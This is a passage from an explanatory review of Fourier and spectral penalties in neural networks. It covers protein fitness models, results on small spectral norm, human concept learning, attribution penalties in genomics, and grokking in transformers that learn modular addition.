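| Same network without the penalty | 0.41 |
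| Random forest | 0.36 |
| Lasso on all interactions | 0.18 |

The measured spectrum has three large single-site coefficients and several smaller interactions. The penalty removed false high-order terms from the network's spectrum, while both tree methods kept several. The full lasso found two of the three large coefficients but added a false three-way term. When limited to single-site and pairwise terms, the lasso still missed the third large coefficient, but its R² rose from 0.18 to 0.53. A few wrong terms can therefore change these scores a lot, so small score differences between models mean little.

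Aghazadeh and colleagues expect that the penalised network would have learned more high-order interactions if it had been trained on more data. So a term can be missing from the list only because ten examples were too few to support it.

On the fluorescent protein with 13 varied sites, the penalty lowered the normalised squared error of the coefficients by more than 0.07 at every training size. This improvement is not independent of the gain in prediction, because Parseval's identity makes the squared error of the coefficients proportional to the squared error of the predictions over all variants.

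The protein's three-dimensional structure provides a more independent check, because neither network was trained on it. Aghazadeh and colleagues used the networks' interactions to predict which pairs and triplets of the varied sites touch, meaning that they lie within 4.5 ångströms of each other. The F1 score combines the share of predicted contacts that are real with the share of real contacts that are predicted. The penalty raised this score from 0.67 to 0.76 for pairs, but only from 0.66 to 0.68 for triplets.

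The improvement for pairs suggests the penalty revealed some physically meaningful interactions. But F1 depends on how common contacts are. If half of all pairs touched, predicting a contact for every pair would score 0.67. Touching is also an imperfect test of interaction, since distant sites can interact and neighbouring sites may not.

Some functions cannot be described by a short list of Fourier terms. For avGFP, whose interactions seem to be many and small, a reader could learn the main single-site effects from the largest terms, but not how the penalised network differed from the ordinary one.

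### What a single term means

Aghazadeh and colleagues write that each term of a Fourier expansion "can be easily explained", and give this function of five sites as an example:

f(x) = 12x₁x₄ − 3x₃ + 6x₁x₂x₅

They conclude from the second term that a mutation at site 3 lowers fitness, which is correct if +1 stands for a mutation. Site 3 appears in no other term, so mutating it always lowers the output by 6. They conclude from the first term that sites 1 and 4 interact and, because its coefficient is positive, that the interaction raises fitness.

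The second half of that reading is misleading, because the x₁x₄ term adds 12 when both sites are mutated and also when neither is. The whole function gives 9 for the unmutated protein, −3 with a mutation at site 1, −15 with a mutation at site 4 and 21 with both. The double mutant's fitness is therefore 12 higher than the unmutated protein's, and all of this increase comes from the three-way term, which doesn't contain site 4. The coefficient of x₁x₄ shows that fitness is on average 24 higher when the two sites are in the same state than when they differ.

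A Fourier coefficient describes an average over every state of the other sites, so it summarizes the whole function well. But a biologist who wants to know what happens to one protein has to add up several terms.

Several terms together can also hide a simple rule. Consider

½(x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)

When x₃ = +1, this equals x₁, and when x₃ = −1, it equals x₂. The function uses the third bit to decide which of the other two to return. A reader can see this at once in a decision tree, but needs some algebra to see it in the list of four terms.

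### What a small norm implies

Small decision trees have a small spectral L1 norm. Each leaf corresponds to an AND of the conditions on the path to it, and the function is the sum of these ANDs, each multiplied by its leaf's output. The lecture notes *Kushilevitz-Mansour algorithm for learning decision trees* point out that an AND has a norm of at most 1, however many conditions it has. If every output has size at most 1, the tree's norm is therefore at most its number of leaves.

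A Fourier penalty produces a small norm, and the reader hopes that a small norm implies a simple function. It does in one sense, because a short list of terms is guaranteed to capture nearly all the energy. Kushilevitz and Mansour applied this guarantee to two-valued functions in 1993. For a norm of 3 and wrong signs on at most 5 per cent of inputs, the list has up to 180 terms, which is very compact for a function of 50 bits but long for a person to read.

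Shpilka, Tal and Volk (2013), in *On the Structure of Boolean Functions with Small Spectral Norm*, looked for a description in the form of a tree. They used parity decision trees, which can ask for the product of any set of bits at each step instead of a single bit. The majority of three bits shows how their method works. Its expansion is ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − ½x₁x₂x₃, with norm 2. Ask first for the product x₁x₂:

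- If it is +1, the terms in x₁ and x₂ merge into x₁, and the other two cancel. The function is x₁.
- If it is −1, the terms in x₁ and x₂ cancel, and the other two merge into x₃. The function is x₃.

Either answer reduces the norm from 2 to 1. The resulting rule returns the value of the first two bits if they agree, and the third bit otherwise. It is easy to read and takes two questions, while an ordinary tree needs three.

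The coefficients cancel because the function takes only the values ±1. Its square is therefore 1 everywhere, so for any non-empty set of bits, the products of pairs of coefficients whose sets differ by exactly that set must add up to zero. Some of these pairs therefore have the same sign and others have opposite signs. Fixing the right parity makes some of the coefficients cancel, and repeating this step builds the tree.

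Shpilka and colleagues proved that a function of n bits with norm A has a parity decision tree with at most 2^(A²) × n^(2A) leaves. For a norm of 2 and 20 bits, this limit is 2.56 million leaves, which is uninformative because there are only 1.05 million possible inputs. The limit is informative for longer inputs, such as 100 bits, where it is 1.6 billion leaves for about 10³⁰ inputs. These are worst cases, and in 2013 the researchers knew of no function with a small norm that lacked a small parity tree. If a function with norm A also has only s non-zero coefficients, a tree of depth A² log₂ s is enough.

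A newer result connects the depth to the norm more tightly. Zhang (2026), in *Parity Decision Trees of Depth O(4ᵈ log‖f̂‖₁) for Boolean Functions*, proved that the depth is at most a constant times 4ᵈ times the logarithm of the norm. Here d is the degree of the function as a polynomial modulo 2, which differs from the Fourier degree. The parity of ten bits has degree 1, and the AND of ten bits has degree 10. The bound is useful when d is small. For the AND of ten bits, the factor 4ᵈ is about a million, although ten questions are enough.

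Green and Sanders (2008), in *Boolean functions with small spectral norm*, removed the dependence on n. They showed that a function with outputs 0 and 1 and a norm of at most M can be written by adding and subtracting at most 2^(2^(CM⁴)) simple functions, where C is a constant. Each simple function equals 1 on the inputs that satisfy some list of parity conditions and 0 elsewhere. Even if C were 1, the bound for a norm of 2 would be a number with almost 20,000 digits. Sanders (2018), in *Boolean functions with small spectral norm, revisited*, reduced the bound to a single exponential in roughly M³.

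These theorems describe functions with exactly two output values, while a network's outputs are real numbers. Sanders's version allows outputs to differ slightly from those two values, but the allowed error shrinks exponentially as the norm grows. A classifier often satisfies only a weaker condition, that some function with a small norm is within a fixed distance of its 0 or 1 decisions. Cheung, Hatami and colleagues proved in *Boolean Functions with Small Approximate Spectral Norm* (2024) that Green and Sanders's theorem extends to this case only if the inputs with output 1, and those with output 0, satisfy an additional structural condition. A small penalty at the end of training therefore doesn't guarantee that the network's decisions have a simple structure.

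Even when a small decision tree exists, it can be hard to find. The method of Kushilevitz and Mansour returns a list of Fourier terms even if the function came from a small decision tree. Shpilka and colleagues cite a result showing that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can always find a small ordinary tree that approximates such a function.

### The AND and the parity of ten bits

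Green and Sanders also showed that if a function with outputs 0 and 1 is not zero everywhere, its norm is either 1 or at least 3/2. They showed that the norm is 1 exactly when the function tests whether the input satisfies a fixed list of parity conditions.

The AND of ten bits has 1,024 equal coefficients and a norm of 1. It checks ten conditions, each on a single bit. The parity of ten bits, with outputs 0 and 1, also has a norm of 1, but it checks a single condition on all ten bits and has two coefficients of ½. A function that checks five arbitrary parities of six bits each has the same norm, provided that some input satisfies all five.

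People often use the AND, for instance when they check that an application meets every requirement. A reader who checks the bits of a random input in order can stop at the first one that fails, which means looking at only two bits on average. Parity always requires all ten, because changing any bit reverses the output, so a reader who knows nine of them still has no information about it.

The penalty treats the AND and parity equally only when the AND has outputs 0 and 1. With outputs ±1, the AND has a norm of about 3, while parity still has a norm of 1. Thresholding by the penalty also favors parity. With squared error and labels for every input, λ = 1/512 is enough to delete every term of the 0/1 AND, but it shrinks the coefficient of a ±1 parity by only a thousandth. A Fourier penalty can therefore remove a rule that is easy to read and keep one that people find difficult.

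### What people find difficult to learn

Psychologists have measured how difficult such rules are. In 1961, Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins studied categories that contain four of the eight possible objects with three two-valued features. There are six types of these categories, if those that differ only by renaming or reordering the features count as the same type. The table gives each category as a function with outputs ±1. The formula length is the number of times that features appear in the shortest formula using "and", "or" and "not".

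| Type | Rule | Fourier terms | L1 norm | Formula length | Difficulty for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | The value of one feature | 1 | 1 | 1 | Easiest |
| II | Whether two features agree | 1 | 1 | 4 | Second |
| III | One feature decides which of the other two counts | 4 | 2 | 6 | Middle |
| IV | Majority of the three | 4 | 2 | 6 | Middle |
| V | One feature, reversed if the other two are both present | 4 | 2 | 6 | Middle |
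| VI | Parity of the three | 1 | 1 | 10 | Hardest |

The formula lengths come from *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000), and their order exactly matches the order of difficulty for people. But the number of Fourier terms and the L1 norm are each the same for the hardest type as for the easiest.

Feldman extended the experiment to 41 types with three or four features. Participants saw drawings of amoebas whose nuclei differed in shape, size, shading and number. A screen showed every possible amoeba, sorted into examples and non-examples of a species, for 10 to 20 seconds. Participants then classified the amoebas one at a time. Their accuracy fell as the formula got longer.

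People also did better when the smaller group was labelled "examples". Formula length and this labelling effect together explained about half the variation in accuracy between concepts. The L1 norm cannot reflect the labelling effect, because swapping the two labels of a ±1 function only reverses the sign of every coefficient. Feldman also uses this effect to explain why people find "and" easier than "or", which are the same rule with the labels swapped.

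These experiments tested whether people could discover a rule from examples, whereas someone who reads a penalised network's spectrum is given the rule. A person told that "the output is +1 if an even number of these three features are absent" can classify all eight amoebas without error. Parity may therefore be much easier to apply than to discover. But readers usually also want to know why the output is what it is and what would change it, and in a parity function no single feature has an effect of its own.

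In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked participants to estimate apartment prices with the help of a linear model that used either two or eight features. Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. However, they did not follow its advice more closely when doing so would have helped them, and people who saw the weights were worse at noticing the model's large mistakes.

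The study supports the assumption that fewer terms make a model easier to simulate, but it also shows that they don't necessarily make the model easier to use well. The models had no interactions, so the study did not test whether ten single-bit terms are easier to read than one product of ten bits.

### Would another basis suit people better?

One response is to use products of bits written as 0 and 1. In this basis, the AND of ten bits is a single term. The basis also comes closer to the human order for the six types. The rules for types I to VI can be written with 1, 3, 3, 4, 3 and 7 terms, so type I has the fewest and parity (type VI) clearly has the most.

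The new basis makes the coefficients of the five-site function 12x₁x₄ − 3x₃ + 6x₁x₂x₅ easier for a biologist to interpret. The constant, 9, is the fitness of the unmutated protein. The coefficient of site 1 is −12 because a mutation there alone lowers fitness by 12. The coefficient for sites 1 and 4 is 48, the amount by which the effect of mutating both exceeds the sum of the two separate effects. But the function now has 11 terms instead of three, and the terms can be correlated, so the error from dropping one is not simply the square of its coefficient.

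The length of the list also depends on which value of each bit is called 1. The function that tests whether ten bits are all 0 is as easy to understand as the AND of those bits, but it needs 1,024 products. In a protein, the original amino acid is a natural choice for 0, but many other datasets have no natural choice.

Transforming the output can matter as much as changing the basis. Suppose each of five mutations halves a protein's brightness, regardless of which others are present. The brightness has 32 non-zero Fourier coefficients, but its logarithm has only six, one for each site plus a constant. Aghazadeh and colleagues warn that such overall non-linearities can create high-order interactions that would be absent from a simpler description. They removed these non-linearities from some of their datasets before training, but this had little effect on their results.

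### Would a degree limit help?

A limit on the degree would rule out the parity of ten bits, but it would also rule out the AND, since the 56 terms of degree at most two contain only 5 per cent of its energy. Formula length is a better measure for both functions. The AND of ten bits has length 10, while a theorem by Khrapchenko implies that parity needs at least 100. But finding the shortest formula is computationally intractable, as Feldman notes. Formula length also changes in whole steps, so it provides no gradient for training.

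A milder option is to penalise high-degree terms more heavily. One such weighted norm multiplies the size of each coefficient by the cube of its degree and adds the results, which gives 1, 8, 9, 15, 22 and 27 for types I to VI. This matches the human order, except that it separates the three middle types. For ten bits and outputs 0 and 1, the weighted norm is 0.5 for a single bit, 162.5 for the AND and 500 for parity. However, the cube is a choice that happens to fit six known results, and with the square of the degree, types V and VI would tie.

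Limited psychological evidence supports weighting by degree. *Subjective Complexity of Categories Defined over Three-Valued Features* (Aitkin and Feldman, 2006) describes each category as a combination of rules such as "if the object is red, it is not a square". It counts how many rules have each number of features in their "if" part and compares these counts to a Fourier spectrum. Its measure of complexity gives more weight to rules with more conditions.

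Fourteen students learned categories of coloured shapes, and their accuracy fell as this complexity rose. The measure explained only 6 per cent of the variance for categories that split the nine objects into groups of three and six, and 11 per cent for those that split them into groups of four and five. These figures are not comparable with Feldman's 50 per cent, because they include differences between students, while Feldman's analysis used averages for each concept.

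Weighting the penalty by degree would also make it less effective against the two errors that Gorji and colleagues found in ordinary networks. A penalty that falls mostly on high-degree terms would make true high-degree terms even harder to learn and do little to remove false low-degree ones. The resulting list of terms might be easier to read, but it would be less accurate.

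## Does penalising the spectrum of a model's explanations make them clearer?

The full spectrum of a network that takes 1,000 DNA letters as input is far too long to read, so biologists explain its predictions one at a time, with an attribution score for each letter. They look for high scores on motifs, the patterns of about 6 to 20 letters that proteins called transcription factors bind to. But the scores are often noisy, and networks that differ only in their random starting weights can highlight different letters. Tseng and colleagues therefore made clean attributions part of the training objective.

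### How the genomics penalty works

The penalty is λ(1 − Σᵢ wᵢmᵢ), where mᵢ is the share of frequency i in the Fourier transform of the smoothed, gradient-based attribution scores. Tseng and colleagues take the absolute values of the scores first, and they apply the penalty only to sequences with a measured binding site. The weights are

wᵢ = 1 if i ≤ T, and wᵢ = 1/(1 + (i − T)^0.2) if i > T

In a sequence of 1,000 letters, a pattern that repeats every six or seven letters has a frequency of about 143 to 167, and the cutoff T lies in this range. The weight drops to ½ just above the cutoff and then falls slowly, to about 0.24 at the highest frequency. Because the penalty uses the absolute values of the scores, scores that alternate between +1 and −1 count as constant, and only changes in the size of the scores can raise the penalty.

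The attribution penalty favours networks whose importance scores, on each training sequence, come in stretches at least as long as a short motif. If only one letter is important, the scores are as sparse as possible along the sequence, but without the smoothing their Fourier transform would be equally large at all 500 frequencies, about 70 per cent of which are above the cutoff. Unlike an L1 penalty on the function's own coefficients, the attribution penalty doesn't limit the number of terms or interactions.

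### Prediction and stability

Tseng and colleagues used four datasets. Three record where transcription factors bind: SPI1 in four cell types, GATA2 in three, and Nanog, Oct4 and Sox2 in mouse embryonic stem cells. The fourth records which stretches of DNA are accessible to proteins in K562 leukaemia cells. They trained two kinds of convolutional network on each dataset. Binary models read 1,000 letters of DNA and predict whether there is a peak of binding or accessibility at the centre. Profile models read 1,346 letters and predict the strength of the signal at every letter.

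The networks were evaluated using attributions from DeepSHAP, which compares the output for a sequence with the outputs for shuffled versions of it. The table gives the test accuracy of the best of 30 binary models with and without the penalty, and the penalty's effect on how similar the attributions are between random starting points.

| Dataset | Accuracy, binary models | Similarity, binary models | Similarity, profile models |
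|---|---|---|---|
| SPI1 | 88.0% → 88.3% | +40% | +22% |
| GATA2 | 85.5% → 86.2% | +33% | +6% |
| Nanog, Oct4, Sox2 | 84.6% → 85.4% | +21% | +14% |
| K562 accessibility | 90.0% → 90.4% | +63% | +12% |

The penalty also made attributions change less when the training data shrank. For profile models trained on all the data and on 1 per cent of it, the penalty raised the similarity between their attributions by 18 per cent for GATA2 and nearly quadrupled it for K562. Some of these gains may come from smoothness alone, because two smooth curves can resemble each other more than two noisy ones even if they highlight different things.

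The small gains in accuracy depend partly on the baseline models, which had no L1 or L2 penalty on their weights. On SPI1, an L2 penalty on the weights improved prediction more than the Fourier penalty did, but it made the attributions worse. The researchers ranked letters by importance and scored how well the ranking picked out those inside measured peaks, using the area under the precision–recall curve (auPRC). The auPRC was 0.595 with no penalty, 0.585 with the L2 penalty and 0.616 with the Fourier penalty. A random ranking would score about 0.2, because a peak covers about 200 of the 1,000 letters.

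### Agreement with known binding sites

The penalty had its largest effect on artificial sequences, where the researchers knew which letters belonged to SPI1 motifs. It raised the share of importance on those letters from 22 to 66 per cent.

For real DNA, they checked the importance scores against independent, high-resolution data on where proteins bind. In profile models, the penalty raised the share of importance inside these sites from 69 to 79 per cent for Nanog, Oct4 and Sox2, and from 24 to 30 per cent for K562. In binary models, the share rose by only about two points for the first group and one point for K562. A program that groups similar high-scoring stretches found two known Nanog motifs in the penalised profile model's scores but missed them in the ordinary model's.

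The auPRC improved in 10 of 12 comparisons with peaks or binding sites and fell slightly in the other two. Both declines were in binary models, one on the Nanog, Oct4 and Sox2 data and one on K562. Tseng and colleagues attribute them to motifs of other proteins outside the measured site, which also help predict a yes-or-no label. They found such motifs in the highlighted regions, but this doesn't show how much of the decline the motifs account for.

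### What the reviewers objected to

NeurIPS accepted the paper and published its reviews. Several reviewers wanted comparisons with other methods, and the final paper includes two attribution penalties from Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019). The smoothness penalty penalises differences between neighbouring scores, and the sparsity penalty favours putting all the importance on a few letters.

Before tuning for prediction, the smoothness and sparsity penalties matched the Fourier penalty's peak overlap on SPI1, with auPRCs of 0.616 and 0.619, but their predictions were significantly worse. After tuning, their validation losses were 0.268 and 0.269, compared with 0.262 for the Fourier penalty, and their auPRCs fell to 0.601 and 0.597. The smoothness penalty rises at both edges of every motif, and the sparsity penalty is lowest when a single letter has all the importance. The Fourier penalty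 can stay low even when a sequence has many motifs. In this comparison, sparse attributions were less useful than attributions with the right length scale.

A reviewer also asked why a penalty on gradients should improve DeepSHAP scores. The authors replied, in a response NeurIPS also published, that gradients approximate other measures of importance, and that they had evaluated with a different measure to show that the benefit carries over.

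Other objections remain. One reviewer wanted to see the Fourier penalty combined with standard regularisation, but the authors struggled to balance three competing losses. Someone must also designate which sequences should contain motifs, because the method penalises only those. The cutoff could suppress real signals shorter than six letters. The Fourier transform also treats the two ends of a sequence as neighbours, so importance scores near the ends can distort the penalty. Tapering the scores toward zero at the ends would reduce this distortion.

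### Learning the basis instead of the network

Ha, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive wavelet distillation from neural networks through interpretations*, left a trained network as it was and searched for a basis in which its explanations are sparse. Their basis functions are wavelets, short waves that all come from one shape by shifting and stretching it. Unlike a sine wave, a wavelet is confined to one part of the signal. The method learns the shape by minimising

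reconstruction error + validity terms + λ Σ|wavelet coefficients of the signal| + γ Σ|attributions of those coefficients|

The validity terms keep the shape a proper wavelet. A coefficient's attribution is the gradient of the network's output with respect to that coefficient. If the wavelets form an orthogonal basis, these attributions are the wavelet coefficients of the ordinary input gradient, so the last term is an L1 penalty on the spectrum of the explanation. The λ term favours a compact description of the signals, and the γ term favours a basis in which only a few coefficients affect the prediction.

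In a simulation, the output depended on a few coefficients of a known wavelet. The method recovered that wavelet almost exactly from two of three starting shapes and came close from the third. But Ha and colleagues chose λ and γ to match the known wavelet as closely as possible, which can't be done in a real problem, where the wavelet is unknown.

The cell-biology test concerned how cells take in molecules. A protein called clathrin forms a coat around the cargo, and another, auxilin, arrives only if the uptake succeeds. The task was to predict the auxilin signal from 40 successive measurements of clathrin, with 2,936 training examples and 1,005 test examples. An LSTM had an R² of 0.237. Ha and colleagues then fitted a linear model to the six largest wavelet coefficients at each of five scales. Its R² was 0.197 with a standard wavelet and about 0.26 with the learned one, which still left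 about three quarters of the variance unexplained. The linear model ran more than 200 times faster than the LSTM. The learned wavelet detects a large build-up of clathrin followed by a sharp drop, as biologists would expect.

The cosmology task was to estimate the density of matter in the universe from simulated maps of mass. A convolutional network trained on 100,000 maps had a root mean squared error of 0.0116. A simple method that counts peaks in the maps had an error of 0.0103 with filters from the learned wavelet, 0.0126 with the best hand-designed filter and 0.0157 with a standard wavelet. The learned filters resemble ones that cosmologists had already used to find peaks.

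Sparsity doesn't fully explain these gains. In the cell data, the share of coefficients that were both non-negligible in size and relevant to the prediction fell from 0.70 with the standard wavelet to 0.57 with the learned one. In the cosmology data it fell only from 0.62 to 0.61, although the prediction error fell by a third. None of the comparisons included a wavelet learned without the attribution term, so that term's contribution is unknown. The distilled models also predict better than the original networks, so they must compute different functions and are readable replacements for the networks rather than exact descriptions of them.

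### Did the network change, or only its explanations?

A penalty on gradients can fall without any change in the network's predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed this for classifiers that convert one logit per class into probabilities with the softmax function. Adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but can give the logits' gradients any pattern. This shift isn't possible in a model with a single yes-or-no output, because the probability determines the logit.

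The encoding of DNA creates another loophole, which affects single-output models too. A network receives each letter as four numbers, one 1 and three 0s. Suppose we add c × (sum of the four numbers − 1) to the output. The sum is always 1 for real DNA, so no prediction changes, but the gradient at that position shifts by c. If c can vary with the position and the sequence, the gradients can take any pattern.

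Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (*Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, 2026) list gradient components of this kind as a source of noise in attributions. They also note that a network can learn a locally rough function, with unstable gradients, and still predict held-out data well. One remedy they discuss is correcting the gradients of a trained model, which is the subject of Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (*Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, 2023). In the example above, subtracting the average gradient of the four letters removes c completely.

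Several results suggest that the Fourier penalty did more than exploit such loopholes. It lowered the validation loss on SPI1 from 0.269 to 0.262, so it must have changed the predictions. In simulations where binding sequences contained up to four percentage points more G and C than others, the penalised network's attributions also showed less reliance on this difference than the ordinary network's.

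The improvement also carried over from gradients to DeepSHAP scores, which was not guaranteed because attribution methods can disagree. In *Position*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) compared five attribution methods on three genomic models and found that the average rank correlation between any two methods was at most 0.37.

Tseng and colleagues compare networks trained in different ways, so their results don't show how much of the improvement would come from simply smoothing an ordinary network's scores after training. A useful control would compare those smoothed scores with the penalised network's.

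Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, compared two ways of making explanations of image networks smoother. They measured the explanations' average spatial frequency, which is lower for smoother ones. Raw gradients of a ReLU network had a frequency of 0.390 in the paper's scaled units. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of an image, lowered this to 0.286, but its explanation describes a smoothed version of the network, not the original. Training with a smooth version of ReLU lowered the frequency of the raw gradients to 0.202, and those gradients describe the trained network itself.

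Changing the network can therefore give smoother explanations than filtering them afterwards. It is less clear whether those explanations are more faithful. Mehrpanah and colleagues estimate a method's distortion by how much its frequency differs from that of the raw gradients, so raw gradients have zero distortion by definition.

### When a clean explanation would be wrong

A faithful explanation highlights motifs only if the network uses them. Zhou and colleagues found almost no overlap between attributions and known motifs for two transcription factors, SP1 and TBP, and counted this as a failure of the attribution methods. Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, attribute the low overlap to the prediction task. Their TBP model gave random sequences an average score of 0.98, compared with 0.75 for real binding sites, so it can't have depended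 on the motif. If a Fourier penalty made such a model produce attributions that resembled the motif, they would be misleading unless the model had also begun to use the motif.

Han and Kim also corrected the overlap scores for chance. A randomly placed window of L letters in a sequence of N letters covers, on average, a share L/(N − L + 1) of a motif of the same length. For 268 transcription factors and 512-letter sequences, this share ranges from 0.012 to 0.043, and it is higher when motifs cluster near the centre. After the correction, GATA1 scored 0.48 and MAX scored 0.31, although Zhou and colleagues had chosen GATA1 as a hard case and MAX was supposed to be easy. When models with and without a penalty are compared on the same sequences, the correction would not change which scores higher, because the chance level is the same for both.

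The instability that motivated the Fourier penalty also affects newer models. When Han and Kim fine-tuned a DNA language model on GATA1 five times, the corrected motif overlap ranged from 0.27 to 0.49, although a standard measure of classification performance hardly changed. The first three runs had agreed to within 0.01. These results support Labelson, Tripathy and Koo's argument in *Towards Trustworthy Explanations with Gradient-Based Attribution Methods* (2021) that test performance is not enough for choosing a model to interpret.

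Stable attributions can also highlight the wrong features. The accessibility experiments on K562 use an enzyme that prefers to cut certain DNA sequences. *ChromBPNet* reports that the attributions of profile models partly reflect this preference. A frequency penalty cannot separate the enzyme's preferred sequences from a transcription factor's motif if the two have similar lengths. ChromBPNet instead models the enzyme's bias separately.

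Editing the sequence is a more direct test of whether a network uses a motif. Han and Kim replaced the motif with letters of similar composition and compared the change in the prediction with the change from replacing an unrelated stretch of the same length. Nagai and colleagues also recommend such tests, but warn that the results are only as reliable as the network's predictions for altered sequences.

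## What does a Fourier penalty do to networks that learn modular arithmetic?

Addition modulo p has a known rule, and researchers have worked out step by step how small networks compute it. They can therefore check the structure of a penalised network directly, whereas for protein brightness they can check it only indirectly because the true function is unknown. Small networks learn a sparse Fourier representation of modular addition even without a Fourier penalty, though often only after very long training, so experiments with penalties on this task have mostly measured how much sooner networks learn it.

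### How a transformer adds modulo 113

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to compute a + b modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs as training data. The network represents each number as a 128-dimensional embedding vector. Four attention heads combine information about the two numbers, 512 ReLU units process it, and the output layers produce 113 logits, one for each possible answer c.

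The network adds by rotation. On a clock face, adding five hours turns the hand by a fixed angle, and passing 12 brings it back to the start. The network does the same on a dial with 113 positions. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The calculation has four steps:

1. The embedding converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and ReLU units combine these into the cosine and sine of w(a + b). They approximate the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) and the matching one for the sine.
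3. For each candidate c, the output layers compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).
4. They add these cosines over several frequencies to get the logit of c.

Every cosine equals 1 when c is the correct answer, because a + b − c is then a multiple of 113. For any other c, the cosines for different frequencies take different values and partly cancel.

The network used five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would barely separate the answers, because the correct answer would score 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answer would score cos(2π/113) = 0.998. If the five frequencies have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is off by 16, scores 2.6.

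Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing parts of the trained network and measuring the cross-entropy loss. Guessing uniformly among the 113 answers gives a loss of 4.7.

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the logits with a weighted sum of the five cosines | 0.00000005 |
| Delete all other Fourier components of the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions that carry the five cosines and sines from the ReLU units to the logits | 0.00000012 |
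| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply, while deleting any other frequency did not raise it. Four more runs from different random starting points used three or four key frequencies each, mostly different ones. This variation fits the symmetry of arithmetic modulo a prime, where no non-zero frequency is simpler than another. Recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time, also learn sparse Fourier structure for this task, according to *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*.

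The second and third changes lowered the loss below that of the original network. The trained network therefore still contained surplus components that slightly worsened its predictions, and a sparsity penalty could in principle remove them.

### Few frequencies in the embedding or in the function?

An L1 penalty on the spectrum of the whole input–output function would not lead to five frequencies. Suppose the logits depend only on x = a + b − c, so that

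f(x) = Σ_k A_k cos(2πkx/113)

with 56 amplitudes A_k, none of them negative, and a penalty on their sum. Multiplying every number by a fixed factor modulo 113 can turn any frequency into any other, and it only reorders the wrong answers. The cross-entropy is a convex function of the amplitudes, so averaging them over all these reorderings cannot raise it, and the average has the same sum. The best function therefore gives all 56 frequencies the same amplitude. It is a spike at the correct answer, and a spike has a small L1 norm even though its spectrum is as dense as possible. If the amplitudes add up to 1, the gap between the correct answer and the best wrong one is 0.0015 with one frequency, 0.48 with the five that the transformer used and 1.01 with all 56.

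A penalty on the embedding and unembedding matrices can give a different result, because the logits depend on products of their entries. In a simplified network, a frequency of size e in the embedding and u in the unembedding has amplitude e²u in the logits. Dividing a fixed total of e and of u equally among m frequencies reduces the total amplitude by a factor of m². The gap is then still 0.0015 with one frequency, but it is 0.019 with the five and 0.0003 with all 56. An L1 penalty on the two matrices therefore favours a few frequencies over one or all 56 in this simplified network.

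### Grokking and weight decay

The transformer fitted its training pairs within about 1,400 epochs, but its test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this late generalisation grokking. Training included weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step.

Nanda and colleagues tracked the network's hidden progress in two ways. They deleted the key frequencies from the logits to see how much the network's fit to the training data depended on them, and they kept only the key frequencies to see how well they worked alone. Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training pairs without using the key frequencies. From then until epoch 9,400, it gradually built the rotation algorithm, while the training and test losses barely changed. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised part,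 the embedding became much sparser in the Fourier basis, and the test loss dropped.

Their explanation is that memorising more pairs requires larger weights, while the rotation algorithm needs weights of the same size however many pairs there are. Weight decay therefore favours the algorithm once there are enough pairs. In line with this, networks trained on 60 per cent or more of the pairs generalised at once, and networks trained on 10 or 20 per cent did not generalise within 40,000 epochs. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, the networks did not generalise on this task.

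He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, traced how the surplus frequencies disappear. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 units to add modulo 23, using three quarters of the pairs. At the start, each unit's weights are a mixture of all 11 frequencies. The frequency that starts larger and better aligned between the unit's incoming and outgoing weights outgrows the others. The network first memorises the training pairs and also answers correctly when the two numbers in a training pair are swapped, but fails on all other pairs. Weight decay then removes the weaker frequencies from each unit while the leading one continues to grow, and the test loss drops sharply. After about 10,000 steps, weight decay becomes the dominant force, and test accuracy slowly approaches 100 per cent.

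This pruning happens within each unit. When He and colleagues trained on all pairs, the units together still covered all 11 frequencies. For a fixed number of units, covering all frequencies gave the largest gap between the correct answer and the wrong ones, which agrees with the calculation above for the whole function.

The amount of weight decay matters a lot. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained networks to add modulo 97 on 20 per cent of the pairs. They measured the delay between reaching 99 per cent accuracy on the training data and reaching it on the test data. The table shows their results for a one-layer transformer, with three runs per setting.

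| Weight decay | Runs that generalised within 400,000 steps | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 3 | – |
| 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 203,000 |
| 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 35,000 |
| 1 | 3 of 3 | 44,000 |
| 2 | 3 of 3 | 65,000 |
| 5 | 3 of 3 | 24,000 |

A fully connected network, trained with a different optimiser, had a narrower range of useful weight decay values. It generalised fastest at 0.001 and could not fit the training data at 0.002.

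Random starting points also made a large difference. When Manir and Rupa ran the transformer five times with a weight decay of 5, the average delay was 51,000 steps, more than twice the average in the table. A twofold difference between single runs is therefore weak evidence about whether a method speeds up training.

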